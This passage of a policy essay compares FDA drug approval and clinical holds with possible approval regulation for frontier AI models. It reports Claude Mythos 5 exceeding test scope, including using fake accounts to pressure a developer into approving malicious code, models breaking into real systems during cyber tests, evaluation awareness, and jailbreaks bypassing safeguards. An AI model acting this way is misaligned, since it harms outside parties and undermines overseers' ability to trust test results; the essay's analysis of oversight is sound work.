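The order ended much sooner than the FDA's holds of 2013, which took a median of 111 days to lift even among those lifted within a year. The FDA would also have had until 12 July to give a full explanation, and Fable was back by then. More importantly, the FDA works to fixed deadlines, whereas Anthropic had no date by which it could expect a decision. On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria would restore access and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from the office of Representative Liccardo).

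In August, five senators asked the administration how a company would get notice, present technical evidence, fix a problem and appeal, and how long a decision would take (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). These questions cover most of the procedure for a clinical hold. The senators also noted that OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. A company that restricts access this way, without a formal order, has little to appeal.

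The scope of the Commerce order was a poor fit for the reported problem. Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access, but its American engineers could keep using and training the model. A hold like the one in the 2027 example would have restricted what the model could do, whoever was using it. The order also took Mythos away from security teams for two weeks. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak did not justify this, because it bypassed safeguards on Fable, and Mythos partners already had a version with fewer safeguards.

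Fable was already on general release, so the closest equivalent in drug law is the emergency suspension of an approval, which only the health secretary can order. A cabinet member's signature was therefore appropriate, but nobody had defined what would make a jailbreak an "imminent hazard".

Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A regulator could use a scale like this to set the threshold for a hold, provided that someone other than the developer did the scoring.

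## Whether AI tests can support an approval decision

To decide whether to approve an AI model, a regulator needs tests that measure how dangerous the model is. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed six conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs and asked whether frontier AI met them. They found two main obstacles: rules on testing, development and release would be hard to enforce, and AI evaluation lacked the large samples and well-defined risks that drug reviewers rely on. They stressed that these obstacles did not prove approval regulation impossible for AI, because the conditions could still develop.

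### The six conditions in 2026

Approval regulation needs an identifiable product. For drugs, this is the molecule, and the law helps define it through categories such as "investigational new drug". Carpenter and Ezell found no clear measure of which AI systems were risky enough to regulate, and critics thought the existing definitions covered too many systems or too few. The threshold in the June 2026 executive order covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not settle which systems are risky enough to regulate.

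The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. Drug developers are easy to find because trials are expensive and companies have to claim their patents publicly. The leading AI developers are equally easy to find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that took part, which were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But many more firms build products on these developers' models or modify published weights, and Carpenter and Ezell doubted that such firms could test as thoroughly as the original developer.

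Testing must be visible too. The FDA knows that a drug trial is taking place because the sponsor has filed an IND, and hospitals, funders and statisticians usually know as well. An AI developer can run a million tests without anyone outside noticing, and may lose track of them itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, from cyber tests in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR and which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That search was thorough, but the company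 had gone seven months without knowing about the January break-in.

Outsiders have since gained more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October. The public sees much less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The FDA also keeps trade secrets from the public, but it has a legal right to see them, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

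Development also has to be visible to regulators. A secret medicine is difficult to sell, because patients want their insurance to pay and insurers keep lists of the drugs they cover. An AI developer doesn't have to sell its model, but a large training run is hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell thought computing providers could detect such runs, but warned that other countries might not cooperate.

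Finally, whether oversight is practical depends on the industry and the institutions around it. The FDA deals with a manageable number of firms and gets a lot of help from doctors. AI has no profession that stands between the product and its users as prescribers do. It also has nothing like the more than 60,000 examiners whom government agencies employed to oversee American banks in 2022. Even drug regulation struggles with enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

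### What 3,000 clean results show about a drug

The most important condition for a reviewer is having tests that measure risk. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Toxicologists know to check the liver because it breaks down many drugs, and they have decades of data on what different degrees of damage lead to.

Suppose 3,000 people take the blood-pressure drug in its trials and none has liver failure. The drug might still carry some risk of it. If each patient has a probability p of liver failure, the chance of no cases among n patients is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 patients, the company can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about one in 1,000, at least for patients like those in the trials.

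That is a modest assurance for a drug that a million people might take, since almost 1,000 of them could still have liver failure. If the true rate is one in 20,000, trials of this size have an 86 percent chance of showing no cases.

Blood tests let reviewers detect rarer dangers. The FDA's guidance on liver injury relies on a rule of thumb called Hy's law. Investigators look for patients whose liver enzymes rise to at least three times the upper limit of normal while their bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, rises to more than twice its upper limit. If nothing else explains the pattern, roughly one such patient in ten will die or need a transplant.

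So if two of the 3,000 patients show this pattern, reviewers can estimate the rate of fatal or near-fatal injury at about 2/3,000 × 1/10, or one in 15,000. The trials were far too small to observe that rate directly. An estimate from two cases is rough, but it could easily lead reviewers to reject a drug for high blood pressure, because many safer treatments exist.

### What an AI test counts

AI tests also produce rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's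 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. That is a respectable measurement of how this model behaves in this test. But a reviewer who wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe has no equivalent of the one-in-ten figure in Hy's law. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand such episodes would lead to a catastrophe, or one in a billion, or whether a catastrophe would begin with this kind of behaviour at all.

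Carpenter and Ezell connect this problem to the economist Frank Knight, who described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. They suspect that AI is worse because no one has listed some of the possible events. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, shares this weakness because testers mostly try what they can imagine.

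Some tests of misuse come closer to a clinical trial because they have a control group and a result that researchers can count. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a task related to, for example, making a biological weapon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had seen concerning results in such trials. But the participants are volunteers rather than terrorists, and the task has to stop well short of a weapon. A reviewer can learn how much the model helps with the task, but must still guess how many more attacks the model would lead to.

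### Why clean AI results prove less

Suppose a developer gives its model 3,000 office tasks in a closed environment and the model never breaks into anything. The rule of three again gives an upper bound of one break-in per 1,000 tasks, but only if the tasks are independent and drawn at random from the work the model will really do.

Test tasks are rarely a representative sample of real tasks. Suppose one real task in 100 involves a password left in a file, and the model misuses the password in 5 percent of those tasks, or one real task in 2,000 overall. If the developer's test tasks contain no such passwords, the model will pass them all, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million. If every test task contains one, 3,000 tests should produce about 150 failures. A deliberately unrepresentative test can therefore be very good at finding a danger that somebody has thought of, but its failure rate is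 a poor guide to how often the danger will arise in ordinary use.

Test runs are also less independent than patients, because 3,000 runs may all use the same weights in a few similar environments. If the developer runs 30 environments 100 times each, and a flaw appears in either all or none of an environment's runs, the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. All four of the break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of configuration error. Scanning hundreds of millions of unrelated transcripts could reveal other incidents, but it could not show how the models would behave the next time a closed environment leaked.

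Attackers search for a request that works and then reuse it, so a request too rare to appear in any random sample may become common within a day.

AI testers have an advantage over drug researchers because they can collect much larger samples. If a model handles 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day takes 30 million tests without a failure, which is far too many for a drug trial but feasible for short AI tests. However, larger samples do not correct for test tasks that differ from real use.

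These tests support a refusal more easily than an approval. Nine bad runs out of 43 are enough to justify a clinical hold, but if all 43 had been clean, the true failure rate in that one test could still have been as high as 7 percent.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tablet, which has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home, an AI model may pick up clues that it is being evaluated and act differently as a result. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, when the evidence came mostly from research papers, and developers now report measurements of it.

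*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's latest figures on evaluation awareness. For the system card released with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

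As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, so the 43 percent figure does not show that the model behaved better than usual in those tests. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise have met, or it might act more recklessly because it assumes that nothing around it is real. In the four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

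For an approval decision, how much recognition affects the results matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a model recognises a random 43 percent of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. The other 1,710 clean results would still put the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour at about one in 570, which is not much worse than the one in 1,000 from all 3,000. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a test that offers a model the chance to seize control of a data centre is probably easier to spot than one about a spreadsheet. If the model recognises all of the tests that matter most, a reviewer can learn nothing about those dangers from the clean results.

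XenoSpectrum reports that newer Claude models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. A drug reviewer would not accept a study that left it unclear whether patients had improved because of the drug or because they knew they were in a trial. Drug researchers solve that problem by giving some patients a placebo. AI researchers could try to suppress the models' internal signs of recognizing a test and run the same tests again, or compare test results with logs of real work, but neither method is yet as well established as a placebo control.

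Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

That risk report gives a good idea of what an AI marketing application might look like. It is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic uses a chain of claims to judge the danger that a model with bad goals causes a catastrophe. The claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

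In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

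An FDA reviewer who reached those conclusions about a drug would have to refuse it. Under the law, too little information about safety is a reason for refusal, even if the reviewer expects the drug to be safe. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging what the risk probably was, and their judgment could be correct even though the evidence would not meet the standard for marketing approval.

METR had previously accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's while rejecting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report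 alone. It agreed because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in question.

Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous also goes out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to distinguish them. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date it covered. A week later, cheema was already criticising the system card for Mythos 5.2.

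The conditions of the October review also fell short of what an FDA reviewer would expect. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. METR's new access should give later reviews more information.

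More access will help only if there is something definite to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigator. On this view, an approval agency created today would first have to do much basic research.

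### When the product keeps changing

FDA reviewers can add up results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that pooling evidence this way requires comparable units, and that AI systems differ in ways that make this hard. If a developer spreads 3,000 clean tests evenly over ten versions of a model, each version has only 300. The upper bound on the failure rate of the version it wants to release is then one in 100, unless there is good reason to think all ten behave alike.

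Customers can also change the product by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples, or by connecting it to new tools. Either change may alter the risk without the developer knowing.

The FDA has faced this problem with AI medical devices. Since the end of 2022, the law has let it authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each changed version and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that finds lung nodules on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the nodules in a fixed set of test images.

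An AI regulator could borrow this approach for routine repairs. A developer might have permission in advance to fix errors or retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests more often, as long as the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stayed below agreed limits. The approach would work less well for major updates. The nodule software still looks for nodules after the change, but developers usually update a general-purpose model to give it new abilities, which the regulator would most want to review.

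### Weighing benefits without a label

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the use stated on its label, but a general-purpose model has no such specified use. The same model can help a student with algebra, repair a hospital's software, and explain a laboratory technique to someone who wants to spread a disease.

METR and Anthropic both judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but that judgment can't settle whether to approve a model. A low risk of catastrophe may be unacceptable for a slightly better chatbot but worth accepting for a model that would speed up the cure of a common cancer. A reviewer also can't refuse approval just by imagining the worst outcome. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule, because people would also respond to the danger as it developed.

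A regulator could approve a model for some uses but not others, such as programming but not virology. The developer would have to block the forbidden uses with filters, so the reviewer would be judging the filters as well as the weights. Filters can fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (a type of automatic filter) related to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

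Some risks are not tied to any one use, even when filters work. If an agent might break out of its environment while doing ordinary programming, the reviewer has to weigh that risk against the benefits of programming.

### AI devices that the FDA has already cleared

An agency can also approve AI products without resolving these difficulties by requiring less evidence. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested for their effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

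The other 1,354 devices are not necessarily useless or harmful. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber may need only an accuracy test, and the searches could have missed some studies. But even an accurate program may find more abnormalities in scans without helping patients, if many of those abnormalities would never have made anyone ill.

Lunde identifies the use of predicates as one cause. Under the FDA's most common route for devices, a manufacturer does not have to run a trial if it can show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. It would be tempting to treat frontier models the same way, since each version resembles the one before. After ten such steps, the latest version might differ greatly from the only one that anybody had examined closely. Lunde also warns that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales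 in other countries, including poorer ones where nobody has checked that the device works for local patients. A weak approval for an AI model could similarly mislead people into assuming that the agency had tested far more than it had.

### Drug testing took decades too

Defenders of an approval regime can reply that drug testing was also immature when regulation began, as Carpenter and Ezell themselves point out. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over new drugs, although a 1902 law had created something like one for the first vaccines. Over the following decades, pharmacologists and statisticians worked out how to run a good trial, and cancer researchers influenced the system of phases. The FDA's demands developed along with the science. If Congress had waited in 1938 for modern trial methods, the United States would have had no marketing gate for decades.

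Regulation also helped create the evidence. Companies ran better trials because the FDA would not accept bad ones, and experience at the agency led to new methods, including wider use of surrogate endpoints. Carpenter and Ezell expect that lighter rules for AI, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, could produce similar lessons before a full approval system exists. AI researchers could learn faster than drug researchers did, because many of their experiments take hours instead of years.

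The reply is convincing for harms that are frequent enough to study and small enough to survive, but not for catastrophes. Regulators could learn a lot about break-ins by AI agents within a few years, much as doctors learned about liver damage, by recording which warning signs came before the serious cases. Hy's law is useful to reviewers because doctors had watched patients with those blood results die. Regulators could calibrate a warning sign for the loss of control over AI in that way only after several such losses, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst of them might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

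## The costs of two gates: delay, relocation and official discretion

Requiring permission causes delay and gives officials power over applicants. Critics of drug-style regulation argue that it keeps useful products from the public, sends research abroad and invites abuse. There is evidence from drug law on each point, but much of it counts against only one of the two gates.

### Delay

People die when a good drug arrives late, just as they do when a dangerous one is approved. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay responding to Hassett's remark, gives the example of the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. But doctors could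 lawfully prescribe it for those conditions from 1968, so some patients presumably got it before the label changed.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure such costs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied the 1962 amendments, which added the requirement to prove effectiveness. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size, then projected that relationship forward. His model predicted about 40 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was about 16.

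Losing the missing drugs would matter little if they were useless, so Peltzman tested whether doctors had been buying many worthless drugs before 1962. If they had, he reasoned, sales of a typical new drug should have dropped as doctors learned it didn't work, and should have held up better after the amendments. He found little difference between the two periods. He then used prices and sales to estimate how much the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers beyond their price. He estimated that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

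Critics questioned both the fall in new drugs and the value he put on it. The number of new drugs had peaked around 1959, before Congress acted, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes explain the rest of the American decline. Britain had also tightened its controls after thalidomide, so the effect of regulation could be larger.

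Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins, in a 1975 comment on Peltzman's study, doubted that doctors' purchases show what a drug is worth. The FDA's later review of drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone supports their doubt. It found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. Peltzman probably overstated the net cost of the stricter rules, but they must have delayed or prevented some good drugs as well as bad ones.

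How strict the marketing gate should be depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug, such as its side effects, against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They based the harm of rejection on data about the death and disability each disease causes. For 25 of the most lethal diseases, they calculated the trial size and statistical threshold that would minimise expected harm.

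The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual threshold was too lenient.

A simplified case shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't, in trials that detect 90 percent of the working drugs at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The FDA would reject 10 good drugs and approve two or three useless ones. If it loosened the threshold to give each useless drug a 25 percent chance of approval, it would reject fewer than one good drug but approve 25 useless ones. The looser threshold is better only if rejecting a good drug does more than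 about 2.4 times the harm of approving a useless one. That is probably true for a cancer that will soon kill the patient, but probably not for a condition with many treatments.

For AI, the objection is that a general-purpose model is useful almost everywhere, so a single approval decision would delay many uses at once. Out of Control lists reading medical scans, speeding up drug discovery and finding security flaws among them. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months".

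However, most of those 10 to 15 years go to research and trials, and the two gates cause very different delays. If a model stays near the frontier for a year, a 30-day wait takes up about 8 percent of its useful life. A ten-month review like the FDA's for marketing approval would take up more than 80 percent.

The effect of a wait also depends on whether it comes before public release or before internal use. If a regulator delays every public release by 30 days, the public is always 30 days behind, but the gap doesn't grow. Waits before internal use can add up, because developers use each model to help build the next. Suppose a new generation takes 120 days to build and work on it can't begin until the previous model is in use. Ten generations would take 1,200 days without a wait and 1,500 with a 30-day wait for each. Developers could avoid much of this delay by filing before a model is finished.

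The main reply to the delay objection is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the delay. Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year beyond those of existing models, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A 30-day review would forgo about $8 billion in benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 1,200. A ten-month review would forgo about $83 billion and would have to lower the probability by more than about one in 120.

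The review itself has to produce the reduction, though. If officials learn nothing in 30 days that would change their decision, the delay does not benefit the public, and officials can learn little about catastrophic risk from today's tests. The reply is therefore stronger for a short review that can find definite faults, such as a leaking test environment, than for a long one that ends in a guess. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

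Officials may also be too cautious because the public blames them for approving a bad drug but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure. The harm from delay would be harder to measure for AI, because researchers can count patients with an untreated disease but not the discoveries a delayed model might have made.

### Relocation

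A company can avoid the testing gate by holding its trial in another country. A trial run entirely in Australia, for example, does not require an IND, and the FDA may still accept the results later.

Early trials have been moving abroad. According to FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), China overtook the United States in its share of Phase 1 trials in 2021. Between 2020 and 2025, 11 of the largest drug companies spent more than $150 billion for access to early-stage drugs developed in China.

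The 30-day wait accounts for little of the delay before a trial starts. In *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, Nguyen reports that companies take more than a year on average to file the IND after their advisory meeting with the FDA. It often takes two years to get from that meeting to the start of the trial, and 30 days is about 4 percent of two years. China also has an IND process, but it requires companies to start the trial within 12 weeks of filing.

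Karim Mikhail, the head of the FDA's biologics centre, described the causes of delay in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Companies are unsure what a Phase 1 trial requires and fear a clinical hold, so they submit more data than the agency needs. They have one advisory meeting in which to settle questions about animal studies, manufacturing and trial design. After the IND takes effect, ethics review and hospital contracts cause further delay.

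In June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical trials. In BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. blamed a system that "drives too much clinical research overseas". The plan includes the Expedited IND Pilot, which the FDA had proposed that month. The FDA (2026) announced the pilot's final design on 15 September and took applications until 30 October. The agency aims to choose participants by 18 December, who should start filing INDs in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

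A drug company applies with a partner, called a qualified research institution, which may be a university hospital, a contract research firm or a regulatory consultancy. In its June notice, the FDA expected these partners to have experts in animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing, a good record with earlier filings, and access to a Phase 1 site and an IRB. In *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, Wicks (2026) reported that the agency planned to choose companies of different sizes and fields, and mentioned rare diseases, cancer, and cell and gene therapies.

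In the earlier example, the company with the blood-pressure drug learned only after filing that its four-week trial needed a four-week animal study. If it joined the pilot, it would plan the animal studies with its partner and get the FDA's comments on the plan before running the studies. It would then do the same for manufacturing and the trial protocol. The FDA calls this a rolling submission. The comments are not binding, although officials said they intended to "stay true" to them.

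The ordinary 30-day period starts only when the company has submitted the complete IND. The FDA may let the trial begin sooner because its reviewers have already seen the parts, but it can still order a hold. At the same time, the IRB can work from a draft protocol. The FDA acknowledged that this overlap could save some of the most time, since shortening the 30-day review can save at most 30 days. pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that the overall goal is to save six to 12 months.

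The partners only advise, but the FDA expects companies to pay them directly after the pilot. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposed the plan partly because of this conflict of interest, and argued that nobody had shown that IND review is a major cause of delay. Industry groups wanted the partners' role explained more clearly, according to *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026). MassBio (2026), a Massachusetts biotechnology association, asked for published criteria so that small companies could tell whether they qualified.

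An AI regulator could adopt rolling submission. A developer would send in its security plan and its results from smaller models during the main training run. Officials could then spend the 30 days testing the finished model.

That might make a developer less inclined to leave, but leaving may also be easier for a developer than for a drug company. A developer can copy weights to another country within hours and serve American customers from there. Datacentres and experienced staff take longer to move, though a company planning a new datacentre can choose the country with the lightest rules. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper regulation could attract both laboratories and computing facilities.

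Developers can avoid a testing gate more easily than a marketing gate by moving abroad. The United States can require approval for any model offered to American customers, wherever it was trained, but a rule about testing or internal use normally covers only work done in the country. Congress could extend that rule's reach by barring release approval for any model whose developer had skipped the earlier steps abroad, though this would not deter a developer who meant to keep the model in-house.

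Relocation also protects the home country less with AI than with drugs. If a Phase 1 trial in Australia goes wrong, the injured volunteers are in Australia. An AI agent can cause trouble in other countries, as happened when an American company's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

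Competition with China makes the objection more serious, because American rules do not slow Chinese developers. If American developers were six months ahead, a 30-day wait before internal use would shorten their lead by a sixth, and by more if the waits added up over several model generations. A ten-month wait at the same point would erase the lead. A review only before release would shorten the technical lead less, since the company could keep using the model for research, but it would leave internal use unregulated.

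Strict rules sometimes spread to places that had laxer ones. European drug regulators long accepted weaker experiments than the FDA did, asked for summaries instead of full data and set easier standards for approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe then moved towards the American model, and many observers now consider its regulation the stricter of the two. This is probably because companies that wanted to sell in the United States already had to run the more demanding trials, so Europe could ask for the same evidence at little extra cost.

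This history is encouraging for a marketing gate backed by a large market. It is less informative about the testing gate, where the recent movement of Phase 1 trials suggests that countries do compete by letting trials start quickly. Convergence in drug regulation also took decades, and AI regulators may not have that long.

### Official discretion

Some opponents of an FDA for AI think the present arrangement is even worse. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the June executive order might have created such a regime in practice, despite wording to the contrary. After the shutdown of Fable and the delayed release of an OpenAI model, outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

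Cato's analysts dislike the FDA's approach and think it is unsuitable for AI. But they point out that an agency created by Congress has to stay within limits set by Congress, make technical decisions about specific risks, explain those decisions publicly and let companies and scientists challenge them. By contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over export controls that neither it nor the rest of the industry had expected. The analysts therefore want Congress to write a narrow regime, limited to significant risks and with checks on the regulators.

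They go further and claim that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had cooperated with the tests and reportedly refused only to pause the release. It may instead show that cooperating with tests offers little protection if a company later refuses a request, and the case for written rules is strong under either reading.

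A statute would not remove the danger of political favouritism. Cato's analysts say the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons, and they expect an AI agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. That risk is worse for a product that people use to write and argue. Out of Control adds that requiring approval for such a tool looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. This objection is stronger against a rule on release than against a rule on letting an agent change a company's own systems.

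A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture would tend to make approval too easy for established companies, whereas fear of blame makes officials too cautious, and both can happen in the same agency. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work, and an AI agency would depend heavily on the few developers that understand frontier models.

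Out of Control also argues that approval favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. A $10 million filing would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50 percent to the cost of a $20 million one. A regulator could exempt small models that aren't dangerous. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only where a few large firms dominate, because officials can't watch hundreds of developers closely. If so, some advantage for large firms is unavoidable under approval regulation.

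Drug law limits official discretion in several ways, and each limit has a gap:

| Worry | Limit in drug law | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Officials make up a reason to stop a product | The law and FDA rules list the grounds for a hold or refusal | Phrases such as "unreasonable and significant risk" leave a lot to judgment |
| A company can't find out what is wrong | The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days | It doesn't have to publish the explanation |
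| Officials stall | The FDA has 30 days to object to an IND and 30 to answer a complete response to a hold | If it misses the second deadline, the hold continues |
| A company can't challenge the decision | It can seek a hearing and go to court over a refusal to approve | It gets no hearing before a hold, and courts largely accept the FDA's view of the facts |
| Politicians interfere | A division director, not a political appointee, decides on holds | Political appointees can change policy, as with the new one-trial default |

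An AI law could close some of these gaps. It could require officials to publish their reasons for every hold, with dangerous technical details removed, so that outsiders could compare how different companies were treated. It could also end a hold after 90 days unless a more senior official renewed it in writing. Renewal would have to be simple when the danger remained, or a model might go back into use because an official missed the deadline.

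The default rule may matter as much as any of these safeguards. An official who wants to punish a company can block it under a prior-approval rule by leaving its application unanswered, but under a notice-and-wait rule has to issue a signed order stating a ground that others can check.
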